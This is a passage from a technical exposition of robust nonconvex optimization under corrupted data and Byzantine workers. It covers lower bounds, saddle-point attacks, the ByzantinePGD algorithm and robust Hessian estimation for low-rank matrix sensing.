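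*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* shows more generally that filtering and reweighting methods reach the better rates if the covariance is known or the same in every direction, but only order √ε if it is unknown. In training, the gradient covariance is normally unknown and changes with w.

Theorists have evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid this gap without much more data. Most of it concerns statistical-query algorithms, which can obtain the approximate average of any bounded function over the data distribution but have no access to individual examples. Most standard methods, including filtering and local search, can run in this form. Lower bounds for this class suggest that when the covariance is unknown, a fast algorithm needs on the order of d² examples to improve on √ε, or about a trillion for a network with a million parameters. Li and colleagues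 prove a bound of this type for recovering a low-rank matrix. These results don't rule out a fast algorithm of some other kind.

Fast algorithms can do better with more data. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time method that improves on √ε for every sub-Gaussian distribution. For any fixed even number k, it reaches an error of order ε^(1−1/k), with a number of examples polynomial in dᵏ. The method needs to certify that the k-th moments are small in every direction at once, which it does by writing a certain polynomial as a sum of squares. The paper proves that such a certificate exists for every sub-Gaussian distribution, although many researchers had expected some to lack one. At ε = 0.01, using k = 4 lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.032, ignoring constants. For a million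 parameters, however, d⁴ is 10²⁴, and known lower bounds suggest that the number of examples must grow roughly like this for any fast method.

A smaller gap remains even if the gradients are Gaussian with a known covariance. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, prove that polynomial-time statistical-query algorithms cannot improve on order ε√(ln(1/ε)) under strong contamination. In their proof, the adversary hides the corruption in one secret direction. Along that direction, the data matches the low-order moments of a Gaussian with a different mean, and in every other direction it is exactly Gaussian. A random direction reveals almost nothing, and finding the secret one requires high-order moments, of which there are very many. The paper also gives an algorithm that reaches order ε, but its running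 time is d raised to a power of order √(ln(1/ε)).

This last gap disappears if the adversary can only add examples. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* describes a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of order ε in that case. A filter that checks one direction at a time can't distinguish planted points from the tail of a Gaussian until they are about √(ln(1/ε)) standard deviations out. The algorithm instead checks a logarithmic number of perpendicular directions together, since a clean point is unlikely to be far out in all of them. An adversary who can also delete examples can get around this by removing clean points from the tails. To shift the mean by Cσε, the planted points must average about C standard deviations from it. This raises the variance if C is well above 1, but the deletions can bring it back down.

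### Algorithms that see only inexact gradients

Yin and colleagues prove a different kind of limit. Their Proposition 1 concerns algorithms that learn about F only through a Δ-inexact gradient oracle, with Δ ≤ 1. For any such algorithm there is a function F, with gradient and Hessian both changing at a rate of at most 1, such that the algorithm returns a point where

‖∇F(w)‖ > Δ/2 and the smallest eigenvalue of ∇²F(w) is below −√Δ/2.

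The proof needs only one parameter. Consider all the waves

F(w) = Δ^(3/2) sin(w/√Δ + s),

where s can be any number. The gradient is Δ cos(w/√Δ + s), which never exceeds Δ in size. The oracle may therefore answer 0 at every w, whatever s is. The algorithm learns nothing about s, so its output w cannot depend on s. Once w is fixed, choose s so that w/√Δ + s = π/4. The gradient at w is then Δ/√2, about 0.71Δ, and the curvature is −√Δ/√2, about −0.71√Δ.

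For Δ = 0.01, the waves are 0.001 high and repeat every 0.63. The algorithm returns a point with a gradient of 0.007 and a curvature of −0.07. Other choices of s make one of these worse. The gradient can be as large as Δ, or the curvature as low as −√Δ. If s is random and uniform over a full period, the gradient exceeds Δ/2 in size with probability 2/3, so the bound also applies to randomized algorithms.

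The √Δ comes from the limit on how fast the Hessian may change. The wave Δλ sin(w/λ) has a gradient of at most Δ for any λ, and its curvature reaches −Δ/λ. A smaller λ therefore hides stronger negative curvature, but it also raises the third derivative, which reaches Δ/λ². The Hessian limit keeps the third derivative at or below 1, so λ must be at least √Δ and the curvature cannot go below −√Δ.

Yin and colleagues also give an algorithm that returns a point where the clean gradient is at most 4Δ, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The algorithm's curvature guarantee is of order −Δ^(2/5), ignoring logarithms and the dimension. For Δ = 0.01, that is about −0.16, whereas −√Δ would be −0.1. Yin and colleagues leave open whether 2/5 is the best possible power.

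The proposition does not show that these points have high loss. Each wave varies by only 2Δ^(3/2) from top to bottom, or 0.002 for Δ = 0.01. The proposition also doesn't cover algorithms that use the examples in other ways, for instance to estimate the Hessian. An adversary who plants data has less freedom than the oracle, because the same planted examples determine the errors at every w. The two-distribution construction, however, limits every algorithm that receives the corrupted data.

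### Median, trimmed mean and filtering with many workers

In distributed training, the floor also depends on how much data each worker holds. Suppose n workers have m examples each, all from the same distribution, and b of the workers, a fraction ε = b/n, are Byzantine. Each honest worker sends the average of m gradients, which has a spread of σ/√m rather than the σ of a single gradient. Byzantine workers then have to send messages closer to the honest ones to avoid detection, so they do less damage as m grows.

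Observation 2 of Yin and colleagues gives the corresponding lower bound. For some learning problems, every algorithm has, with constant probability, a clean gradient of at least order

ε/√m + √(d/(nm)).

The proof uses the d-dimensional version of the loss above, ½‖w − z‖², with Gaussian z. The clean gradient at w is w minus the mean of z, so a lower bound for estimating a Gaussian mean applies directly. The first term comes from corruption, and the second is sampling error, which would remain even if every worker were honest.

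Yin and colleagues compare three ways to combine the workers' gradients. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Iterative filtering looks for directions in which the gradients vary too much across workers and reduces the weight of the workers responsible. The table gives each method's error bound, without constants and logarithms, and its value for 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, with 10,000 examples per worker.

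| Method | Order of the gradient error | d = 1 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d/√m + d/√(nm) + √d/m | 0.0021 | 1.03 |
| Trimmed mean | εd/√m + d/√(nm) | 0.0020 | 2.00 |
| Iterative filtering | √ε/√m + √d/√(nm) | 0.0042 | 0.035 |
| Lower bound for any method | ε/√m + √d/√(nm) | 0.0020 | 0.033 |

With one parameter, the median and the trimmed mean come close to the lower bound, while the bound for filtering is twice as large. With 1,000 parameters, the bound for filtering is about thirty times smaller than the median's, and nearly all of it is sampling error.

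The dimension d affects the bounds for the first two methods in two ways. First, small errors in each coordinate add up, which contributes a factor of √d. Second, the bound must hold at every w that training might visit, so Yin and colleagues cover the parameter space with a fine net of points and control the error at all of them together. The number of points grows exponentially with d, which can add another factor of √d. This second factor affects only the sampling term for the median, but it also affects the corruption term for the trimmed mean. It may be a product of the proof, since the table gives upper bounds rather than measured errors.

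The last term for the median, √d/m, is present even if every worker is honest, because the median of the workers' averages differs from the mean when the gradients have a skewed distribution. This difference shrinks as m grows and the averages become more symmetric.

Filtering avoids the extra dependence on dimension because it works on whole vectors, but its corruption term contains √ε instead of ε. Yin and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian gradients, so an algorithm with unlimited time could do better, but the filter isn't given the gradient covariance, so its term stays at √ε. Its guarantee matches the lower bound when ε is a fixed constant, but not when ε is very small and each worker has few parameters to estimate. Filtering also takes more computation, since this version solves a convex optimisation problem each time it reweights the workers, whereas the median and trimmed mean take little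 more than sorting.

All these bounds assume that the honest workers' data comes from one distribution. Differences between their distributions create a lower limit on the size of the clean gradient that does not shrink with m. When the workers share one distribution and draw fresh examples at each step, a server can avoid such a limit by tracking each worker over time to average out the noise.

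## Attacks that hold training at a saddle point

Near a good minimum, an error floor of Δ does little damage, but near a saddle point it can stop training. The clean gradient there is smaller than Δ, so an adversary who controls the error can cancel or reverse the gradient. Yin and colleagues call this the saddle-point attack. They illustrate it with two small examples and propose a defence, ByzantinePGD (Byzantine perturbed gradient descent), whose guarantee covers curvature as well as the gradient.

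### A hilltop in one dimension

One example is the W-shaped function F(w) = (w² − 1)²/4. Between −1 and 1, its gradient w³ − w has absolute value at most |w|, so a Δ-inexact gradient oracle may return 0 wherever |w| ≤ Δ. Gradient descent started at such a point never moves, because every step has length zero. If Δ is at most 1/2, the excess loss there is at least 9/64, or about 0.14.

Cleaner data, meaning a smaller Δ, narrows this trap but doesn't lower the loss inside it. For Δ = 0.1, every point with |w| ≤ Δ has a loss of at least 0.245, and this minimum rises towards 1/4 as Δ shrinks. If training starts at a random point between −r and r, with r larger than Δ, it starts in the trap with probability Δ/r, which is 10% for Δ = 0.1 and r = 1. If Δ exceeds 0.385, the largest gradient magnitude between the two minima, the oracle can stop descent anywhere between them.

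The same error does very little harm on the convex function F(w) = (w − 1)². A gradient step of size 1/2 with error e lands at 1 − e/2, so the excess loss after one step is at most Δ²/4. For Δ = 0.1, this is at most 0.0025, about a hundred times less than in the trap. Yin and colleagues state a looser bound of order Δ, which is still small.

The adversary can also push w back towards the hilltop. At w = 0.05 the true gradient is about −0.05, so descent should move right, away from 0. With Δ = 0.1, the oracle can return 0.05 instead, which sends w left. The adversary can create a fake local minimum at the hilltop by adding 2w to the true gradient wherever |w| ≤ Δ/2. The oracle then returns w³ + w in that region, which is the exact gradient of a function with a minimum at 0.

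An attacker who can only plant data can do this too. Take the loss f(w; z) = (w² − z)²/4, which fits w² to a target z, and let every clean example have z = 1. The clean objective is then the W-shaped function. If the attacker replaces 1% of the examples with ones that have z = −199, the average target becomes −1 and the average gradient becomes w³ + w, which is zero only at w = 0. Sever trains to a stationary point of the corrupted objective, so it arrives at w = 0. The gradient w(w² − z) is zero there for every z, so all the scores are zero and the filter removes nothing. Sever therefore returns the top of the hump. The clean gradient is zero at that point, as Sever's theorem guarantees, but the excess loss is 1/4. The attacker can plant a smaller fraction of examples by using a more extreme target. For ε = 0.0001, the attacker needs z = −19,999.

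Robust gradient descent has a better chance of resisting the attack because it filters at every step. At w = 0.5, each planted gradient is about 100 and easy to detect, but the planted gradients shrink as w approaches 0. With σ = 1 and the limit of 12σ² from Sever's proof, the filter keeps them all once |w| is below about 0.17, and descent then takes w to 0.

### Why small random perturbations fail

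With exact gradients, the standard remedy for saddle points is to add a small random vector to w whenever the gradient is small and then continue descending. Yin and colleagues show how corrupted gradients defeat this remedy, using a function of two parameters that near the origin has the form

F(w) = ½w₁² − (λ/2)w₂².

The loss rises along w₁ and falls along w₂, and λ is the strength of the negative curvature. The gradient is (w₁, −λw₂). An exact gradient step of size η multiplies w₂ by 1 + ηλ, so any nonzero w₂ grows until w leaves the saddle.

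While |w₂| is at most Δ/λ, however, the oracle may answer (w₁, 0), because the error λ|w₂| is within its budget. Then w₂ stays where it is and w₁ shrinks to 0. The trap is a strip around the w₁ axis that extends a distance Δ/λ to each side. If the perturbation is uniform over a disc of radius r, the probability of being caught is the share of the disc's area inside the strip. With q = Δ/(λr), this probability is

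(2/π)(arcsin q + q√(1 − q²)) if q < 1,

and 1 if q ≥ 1. For Δ = 0.01, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.1, q is 1/2 and the probability is 61%. Always perturbing by the full length r, in a random direction, lowers it to (2/π) arcsin q, or 33%.

Repeating the perturbation helps only if it is long enough. Ten independent perturbations from the disc all fail with probability 0.7% when q = 1/2, but they are certain to fail when q ≥ 1. Perturbations meant for exact gradients can easily be too short under corruption, because with exact gradients a perturbation no longer than the target accuracy for the gradient is enough. Under corruption, that accuracy can't be much better than Δ, and a perturbation of length Δ gives q = 1/λ. If F is 1-smooth, λ is at most 1, so such a perturbation fails at every saddle of this form.

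More parameters make it harder to escape by random perturbation. A random vector of length r in d dimensions has a component of only about r/√d along any given direction, so with a million parameters, the perturbation has to be roughly a thousand times longer to leave a strip of the same width.

### How ByzantinePGD works

ByzantinePGD needs a robust gradient estimator with error at most Δ, such as the median, trimmed mean or iterative filtering. F must be L-smooth, and its Hessian must change at a rate of at most ρ, so that ‖∇²F(w) − ∇²F(v)‖ ≤ ρ‖w − v‖. The server then proceeds as follows:

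1. Take gradient steps of size 1/L, using the robust estimates, until the estimated gradient has length at most 3Δ. Call the point reached the candidate.
2. Add a random vector to the candidate, drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r.
3. From this perturbed point, take up to T more steps with the robust estimates.
4. If w gets a distance R or more from the perturbed point, treat the candidate as a saddle point and resume step 1 from the new position.
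5. If it does not, go back to the candidate and repeat steps 2 to 4 with a fresh random vector. After Q failed rounds, return the candidate.

Yin and colleagues set r = 4Δ^(3/5)d^(3/10)/√ρ and R = Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5)/√ρ. For small Δ, the perturbation r is much larger than Δ. With d = ρ = 1 and Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, r is 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 40,000 times Δ. The proof assumes nothing about what the adversary knows, except that the adversary can't predict the server's random numbers.

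Several earlier methods check for an escape by looking for a fall in the loss. Here the server would have to estimate the loss from reports that may be false, whereas it always knows how far w has moved. Distance is a safe substitute because w can't travel far by gradient steps without lowering the clean loss. A step of length s lowers F by at least Ls²/4 − Δ²/L. If T steps cover a distance R, their squared lengths add up to at least R²/T, so together they lower F by at least

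LR²/(4T) − Δ²T/L.

The perturbation can raise F by at most 4Δr + Lr²/2. With the chosen r, R and T, F decreases by more than this when w moves a distance R, so the clean loss goes down even if an adversary caused the movement to fake an escape.

### Why the stuck region is thin

A starting point in the ball around the candidate is stuck if the adversary has a strategy that keeps w within R of it for all T steps. The set of these points, the stuck region, can have a complicated shape, but the proof depends only on its thickness along the escape direction, which is the eigenvector of the Hessian with the most negative eigenvalue, −γ.

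Suppose descent is run from two starting points that differ only along the escape direction, by at least μ, and the adversary may choose the gradient errors on the two paths separately. If F were exactly quadratic and the gradients exact, each step would multiply the gap between the paths by 1 + γ/L. Gradient errors and variation in the Hessian over the region can slow this growth. In each step, the errors change the gap by at most 2Δ/L, and the Hessian's variation changes it by at most 2ρ(R + r)/L times its current size.

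If μ is at least Δ/(ρ(R + r)), and γ exceeds ρ(R + r) by a large enough logarithmic factor, these effects remove at most half of the growth. The gap then grows by a factor of at least 1 + γ/(2L) per step and reaches 2(R + r) within T steps, where T is of order L/γ times a logarithm. If both starting points were stuck, each path would stay within R of its start, and since the starts are at most 2r apart, the gap would stay below 2(R + r). So at most one of the two points can be stuck.

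On any line parallel to the escape direction, the stuck points therefore lie within a distance μ of each other. Yin and colleagues deduce that the stuck region fills at most a fraction 2μ√d/r of the ball. The factor √d appears because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies within about r/√d of any slice through its centre. They set r to 4μ√d, so the fraction is at most 1/2. Each round at a saddle point with curvature below −γ then succeeds with probability at least 1/2, and the probability that ten rounds all fail is below 1/1,000.

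### The guarantee

Theorem 3 of Yin and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ByzantinePGD returns a point where

‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ 4Δ, and

the smallest eigenvalue of ∇²F(w) ≥ −1900(√ρ + L)Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5) ln(10/Δ).

The gradient bound is the stopping threshold, 3Δ, plus the estimator's error. The number of steps is of the same order as for ordinary gradient descent with accuracy Δ, apart from a factor of Q, which depends only logarithmically on δ and the other quantities.

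The powers of Δ and d come from a trade-off in choosing R. Set L = ρ = 1 and ignore constants and logarithms. The Hessian can change by about R over the region, so the method can only detect negative curvature γ of order R or more. The stuck region has thickness of order Δ/R, so the perturbation r must be of order √d·Δ/R to get out of it. An escape takes about 1/γ steps and lowers the loss by about γR², or R³, which must exceed the r² that the perturbation may have added. Hence R³ must be at least dΔ²/R². The smallest R that satisfies this, and with it the smallest detectable γ, is

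(dΔ²)^(1/5) = Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5).

The constants in the theorem are very large. For L = ρ = d = 1, the curvature of F is always at least −1, and the theorem gives a better bound only if Δ is below about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The prescribed number of steps T is less than one unless Δ is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Yin and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, and they ran no experiments, so the theorem mainly shows how the guarantee scales.

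### A model with a billion parameters

The bound is the product of d^(1/5) and Δ^(2/5), which equals (Δ√d)^(2/5), so multiplying d by 100 has the same effect as multiplying Δ by 10. The factor d^(1/5) grows slowly, from about 4 for a thousand parameters to 16 for a million and 63 for a billion.

An L-smooth function has no curvature below −L anywhere, so a bound weaker than −L gives no information. Even ignoring the constants and the logarithm, the bound becomes this weak once Δ exceeds 1/√d, which is about 0.00003 for a billion parameters. If Δ is σ√ε with σ = 1, the corrupted fraction ε would have to be below one in a billion for the bound to be informative.

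In distributed training, giving each worker more data lowers Δ. But the sampling error is of order √(d/(nm)), which falls below 1/√d only when the total number of examples, nm, exceeds d². For a model with a billion parameters, d² is 10¹⁸. Li and colleagues describe the curvature bound as uninformative for many problems, including low-rank matrix recovery.

The dimension factor therefore matters much more than the difference between Δ^(2/5) in the upper bound and √Δ in the lower bound. Without that factor, the upper bound is only 10 times the lower bound even when Δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

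### Closing the gap to √Δ

For a model with few parameters, a server can already reach the power 1/2 by measuring curvature directly. Take L = ρ = 1. At the candidate, the server requests gradient estimates a distance h forwards and backwards along each coordinate axis. Their difference divided by 2h approximates one column of the Hessian. Gradient errors add at most Δ/h to the error in that column, and the change in the Hessian over the interval adds at most h/2. With h = √(2Δ), each column is off by at most √(2Δ), and the full matrix by at most √(2dΔ).

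If the measured matrix has an eigenvalue well below −√(2dΔ), the server can lower the loss by moving along the corresponding eigenvector, forwards or backwards depending on the estimated gradient. If there is no such eigenvalue, the true curvature is no more negative than order −√(dΔ). For a fixed number of parameters, this bound matches the lower bound up to a constant. The check takes 2d gradient estimates and beats ByzantinePGD's rate only if Δ is below 1/d³, which is 10⁻²⁷ for a billion parameters.

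With unlimited computation, the dimension factor also disappears. The server can measure the curvature along every direction in a fine grid, with an error of at most √(2Δ) per measurement in any dimension, and so reach order −√Δ. Inexact gradients therefore contain enough information to match the lower bound. However, the number of directions in the grid grows exponentially with d, and matching the bound efficiently is still an open problem.

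Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, found a similar divide for algorithms that see only inexact values of the loss. These algorithms look for a point where the gradient norm is at most α and the curvature is at least −√α in every direction. An algorithm can tolerate errors of order α^(3/2) in the loss if it makes exponentially many queries. With polynomially many, the tolerable error is smaller by a factor of the dimension d, and they prove that this bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

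Jin and colleagues also treat inexact gradients. Their algorithm averages the gradients at many random points near w, which smooths out the errors. If the gradient error is Δ, it reaches a point with a gradient of order Δ√d and curvature of order −(Δ√d)^(1/2). For a billion parameters and Δ = 10⁻⁹, leaving out constants and logarithms, the curvature bound is about −0.006, which is better than ByzantinePGD's −0.016. The gradient bound is worse, at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 4 × 10⁻⁹.

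This result requires the inexact gradients to be the exact gradients of some other fixed function. A Byzantine adversary can choose each answer after seeing the query, and Yin and colleagues point out that smoothing does not work against such an adversary. The case of a poisoned dataset is less clear. The dataset doesn't change during training, so a deterministic estimator returns the same estimate whenever w returns to the same point. But robust gradient estimates generally aren't the gradient of any function, so the result doesn't directly apply.

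Other later methods give the server different information. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues reach a gradient of α and curvature of −√α, but their honest workers send fresh, unbiased gradients at every step, so the server can average out the noise over time. In *Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method* (2021), Ghosh, Maity and colleagues have each worker use its own gradient and Hessian to compute a step that moves away from saddle points. The server discards the longest steps and averages the rest. This limits how far a Byzantine worker can push w, but the worker can still send a step of ordinary length in a harmful direction. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests on logistic regression and a nonconvex form of robust regression, ByzantinePGD needed 25% more iterations than their method.

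None of these methods efficiently reaches order −√Δ in high dimensions when an adversary controls the gradient errors and the server sees only gradients. Li and colleagues give evidence that estimating gradients alone is not enough to make the error independent of dimension. They remove this dependence by also estimating the Hessian robustly from the examples.

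## Robust curvature estimates and exact recovery of a low-rank matrix

At the top of the W-shaped function's hump, planted examples differ from clean ones in their second derivatives but not in their gradients. In the attack that held Sever there, the loss on an example with target z has second derivative 3w² − z. At w = 0, this is −1 for every clean example and 199 for every planted one. With 1% planted examples, the plain average is 1, which makes w = 0 look like a minimum. A robust estimate is −1, which shows that the loss falls on both sides.

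Li and colleagues developed a general method that robustly estimates both the gradient and the Hessian, and applied it to low-rank matrix sensing, a nonconvex problem. There the method reaches a global optimum, and if the measurements contain no noise, it recovers the matrix exactly even though some of the data is corrupt.

### Robust estimates of the Hessian

For a model with D parameters, the Hessian of a single example's loss has D² entries. Li and colleagues treat each Hessian as a vector of length D² and apply a robust mean estimator to these vectors. If the clean Hessians have standard deviation at most σ_H in every direction of this D²-dimensional space, the estimate has an error of order σ_H√ε in the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. No eigenvalue can be off by more than that error. The gradient estimate has an error of order σ_g√ε, where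 σ_g is the gradient spread.

The estimates go to an optimizer that tolerates errors in both. For target accuracies α and β, it repeats these steps:

1. If the estimated gradient is longer than α, take a gradient step of size 1/L.
2. Otherwise, find the most negative eigenvalue of the estimated Hessian. If it is below −β, move a distance s = 2β/ρ along its eigenvector, forwards or backwards according to a coin flip.
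3. If neither applies, return w.

As before, L and ρ limit how fast the gradient and the Hessian of F can change. If the gradient error is at most α/3, each gradient step lowers F by at least α²/(6L). For a curvature step along a unit vector p, Taylor's theorem gives

F(w ± sp) ≤ F(w) ± s∇F(w)·p + (s²/2) p·∇²F(w)p + ρs³/6.

The coin flip makes the gradient term average to zero. If the Hessian error is at most 2β/9, the true curvature along p is below −7β/9, so a curvature step with s = 2β/ρ lowers F by at least 2β³/(9ρ²) on average. With L = ρ = 1 and α = β = 0.1, a gradient step lowers F by at least 0.0017, and a curvature step lowers it by at least 0.00022 on average. Starting from an excess loss of 1, the method stops after at most 4,500 steps on average.

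With order D²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, the theorem guarantees with high probability a point where

‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ Cσ_g√ε and the smallest eigenvalue of ∇²F(w) ≥ −Cσ_H√ε,

for a constant C. If both spreads are 1 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds are 0.1, up to the constant, for any number of parameters, whereas ByzantinePGD's curvature bound grows with D. The method also beats the limit of order √Δ for algorithms that see only Δ-inexact gradients. With Δ = √ε = 0.1, that limit is about 0.32, but it does not apply here because the Hessians supply extra information.

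The curvature bound is independent of D only if σ_H is too. In linear regression, each example's Hessian is xxᵀ, and for standard Gaussian inputs σ_H is √2 in any dimension. But if the scale of the inputs varies from example to example, as the brightness of photographs does, σ_H grows in proportion to √D. The changes in scale make all D diagonal entries of the Hessian rise and fall together, so the variation lies along the identity matrix.

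The theorem also assumes that the optimizer stays within a bounded region. In that region, the losses must be bounded below, and the clean gradients and Hessians must be bounded and change at a limited rate. These limits may grow like a power of D because the number of examples required depends on them only logarithmically.

Li and colleagues justify the bounded region with a property called dissipativity. Far from the origin, the gradient of a dissipative function points outwards, so descent moves back towards the origin. Adding a penalty can make a loss dissipative. If the gradient of F has length at most G, the gradient of F(w) + (c/2)‖w‖² has an outward component of at least c‖w‖ − G, which is positive once ‖w‖ > G/c. The guarantee then applies to the penalised loss instead of F.

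### Matrix sensing

Matrix sensing is the problem of recovering an unknown d × d matrix M* of rank r from indirect measurements. Li and colleagues assume that M* = U*U*ᵀ for some d × r matrix U*. Each example consists of a sensing matrix A, with independent standard Gaussian entries, and a measurement y = ⟨A, M*⟩, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. An adversary may replace a fraction ε of the pairs (A, y). In most earlier work, the adversary could change only y.

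The method searches over d × r matrices U, so D = dr, and uses the loss ½(⟨A, UUᵀ⟩ − y)². On a clean example, the difference in brackets is ⟨A, UUᵀ − M*⟩. This is a weighted sum of independent standard Gaussians, so it has mean 0, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. The clean objective is half that variance:

F(U) = ½‖UUᵀ − M*‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. For d = r = 1 and M* = 1, this is ½(U² − 1)², which is exactly twice the W-shaped function. In general, there are many global minima, because U*R gives the same product for every r × r rotation or reflection R.

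The point U = 0 corresponds to the top of the hump. The gradient of each example is

(⟨A, UUᵀ⟩ − y)(A + Aᵀ)U,

which vanishes at U = 0, so a gradient filter again removes nothing. The clean Hessian there has smallest eigenvalue −2λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of M*. A sufficiently accurate estimate of the Hessian reveals this direction of descent.

F has a benign landscape. Let λ_r be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M*. Li and colleagues use an earlier result that if

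‖∇F(U)‖ ≤ λ_r^(3/2)/24 and the smallest eigenvalue of ∇²F(U) ≥ −λ_r/3,

then U lies within √λ_r/3 of a global minimum. This holds for F but not for the loss on the received data, which can have bad optima even when an adversary only adds correctly measured examples, the setting of Gao and Cheng in *Robust Matrix Sensing in the Semi-Random Model* (2023).

### From any start to a good neighbourhood

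The algorithm requires r, λ_r and a number Γ ≥ 36λ₁ as inputs. It works in the region where the largest singular value of U is at most √Γ, and it can start anywhere in that region. At every global minimum, the largest singular value of U is √λ₁, at most a sixth of √Γ.

The iterates cannot leave this region. If the largest singular value of U exceeds √Γ/2, a gradient step lowers it by at least √Γ/96. The algorithm takes a curvature step only when the estimated gradient is small, which cannot happen when the largest singular value is above √Γ/2. Each curvature step moves U by at most √Γ/36, which is too little to carry it from below that threshold past the region's boundary.

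Inside the region, the variance of the clean gradients is at most 32r²Γ³ in any direction, and that of the clean Hessians is at most 192r³Γ². Let K = Γ/λ_r be the condition number, which the paper calls κ. To reach the neighbourhood of a global minimum, the gradient error must be below a small multiple of λ_r^(3/2), which requires ε to be at most of order 1/(r²K³). The Hessian error must be below a small multiple of λ_r, which requires ε to be at most of order 1/(r³K²). Li and colleagues assume that ε is at most of order 1/(r³K³), which satisfies both conditions. The number of steps is of order r²K³.

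### Why noiseless recovery is exact

Once U is near a global minimum, the method switches to robust gradient descent, which doesn't need the Hessian. If the gradient spread stayed fixed, the error would stop decreasing at some floor. In noiseless matrix sensing, the spread shrinks as U approaches the solution, so the floor does too.

To see this, take the component of a clean gradient along a unit direction Z. It equals

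⟨A, UUᵀ − M*⟩ · ⟨A, ZUᵀ + UZᵀ⟩.

Both factors are Gaussian with mean 0. The first has standard deviation ‖UUᵀ − M*‖, and the second has standard deviation at most twice the largest singular value of U. The standard deviation of their product is therefore at most a constant times √Γ‖UUᵀ − M*‖. If U is at distance δ from the nearest minimum, ‖UUᵀ − M*‖ is at most 2√Γδ, so the standard deviation of the product is at most of order Γδ and the gradient error is at most of order Γδ√ε.

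The step size is 1/Γ, so this error moves U by order δ√ε. With exact gradients, the same step would multiply the squared distance by at most 1 − 2/(3K), which reduces the distance by about δ/(3K). Both effects are proportional to δ, so if √ε is a small enough multiple of 1/K, the reduction exceeds the error at every distance. U then converges to a minimum at a geometric rate, and more accuracy takes more steps but no more data. For K = 36, cutting the distance by a factor of ten would take about 250 steps with exact gradients, and about 500 steps are enough if corruption cancels half the progress.

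At the solution, the model fits every clean example exactly, so all clean gradients are zero. The adversary can make some gradients nonzero, but at least a fraction 1 − ε of them are still zero.

Exact recovery does not contradict the lower bound of order σ√ε on the clean gradient. That bound relied on two clean distributions that differ on only a small fraction of the examples, whereas two different matrices M and M′ give different measurements for almost every A. The adversary would have to change about half of the examples in each dataset to make the two look alike.

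### Noisy measurements

Now let y = ⟨A, M*⟩ + ζ, where ζ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The noise adds the constant τ²/2 to F, so the gradients, Hessians and minimizers of F stay the same. But the gradients of the clean examples now differ from one another at the solution. Their variance is of order (‖UUᵀ − M*‖² + τ²)Γ, and the τ² term doesn't shrink as UUᵀ approaches M*.

If τ is at most rΓ, the final error in the recovered matrix is of order Kτ√ε. For K = 36, τ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.036, ignoring constants. If τ is larger than rΓ, Li and colleagues use a simpler method. The clean average of yA is M*, so they estimate this average robustly and keep only the r largest singular values. The error is then of order τ√ε, which is a weak bound because τ is so large. Estimating M* as the zero matrix gives an error of ‖M*‖, which is at most √r·Γ/36. The bound is smaller than this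 only if ε is below 1/(1,296r), again ignoring constants.

Li and colleagues think that known limits on robust mean estimation make an error of order τ√ε unavoidable, although Gaussian data may allow a smaller error. The minimum error can also be smaller if the adversary can change only the measurements. For linear regression with this type of corruption, *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) finds that median regression has an error of order τε and gives evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on this order.

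### A convex alternative

Matrix sensing with Gaussian measurements is also linear regression if all d² entries of M are free parameters. The loss ½(⟨A, M⟩ − y)² is convex in M. The clean gradient is M − M*, and the clean per-example gradients have variance at most 2‖M − M*‖² + τ² in any direction.

A robust gradient step of size 1 therefore lands within order (‖M − M*‖ + τ)√ε of M*. If ε is below a small constant, each step at least halves the distance to M* until the error is of order τ√ε. If τ = 0, the error keeps shrinking to zero, so recovery is again exact.

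This method needs on the order of d²/ε examples, compared with d²r²/ε for the nonconvex one. The fraction of corruption that it tolerates doesn't depend on r or K, and its error has no factor of K. So for this problem, the nonconvex approach has no advantage in how many examples it needs or how much corruption it tolerates. Li and colleagues' result matters because it proves that a robust second-order method can reach a global optimum of a nonconvex problem from any starting point.

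### What the guarantee costs

Since Γ is at least 36λ₁ and λ₁ is at least λ_r, K is at least 36. The tolerated fraction of corrupted examples, which is of order 1/(r³K³), is therefore at most a constant times 1/46,656, even for a rank-one matrix when the algorithm has an accurate estimate of its size. For rank two, ignoring the constant, the limit is 1/373,248, or fewer than three corrupted examples in a million.

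For d = 100 and r = 2, the matrix U has D = 200 parameters, and each Hessian has D² = 40,000 entries. At the largest tolerated ε, recovering a matrix with 10,000 entries takes on the order of D²/ε examples, or about 15 billion. A smaller ε increases this number because the theorem then guarantees more accurate estimates. The convex method would need about a million examples at ε = 0.01, if the constants allow a fraction that large. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, and Li and colleagues report no experiments showing how many examples are enough in practice.

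For a network with a billion parameters, D² is 10¹⁸. At four bytes per entry, the Hessian of a single example would take four million terabytes, and the estimator uses the Hessians of all the examples. With ε = 0.01, the general theorem requires on the order of 10²⁰ examples.

### Evidence that fast algorithms need d² examples

With unlimited computing time, order dr/ε examples are enough for matrix sensing. For d = 100 and r = 2, that is 200/ε, compared with 10,000/ε for the convex method. The algorithm that achieves this generalises the Tukey median and takes time exponential in the dimension. Fast algorithms need about d examples for a fixed rank if the adversary can change only y, but they seem to need about d² if it can also change A.

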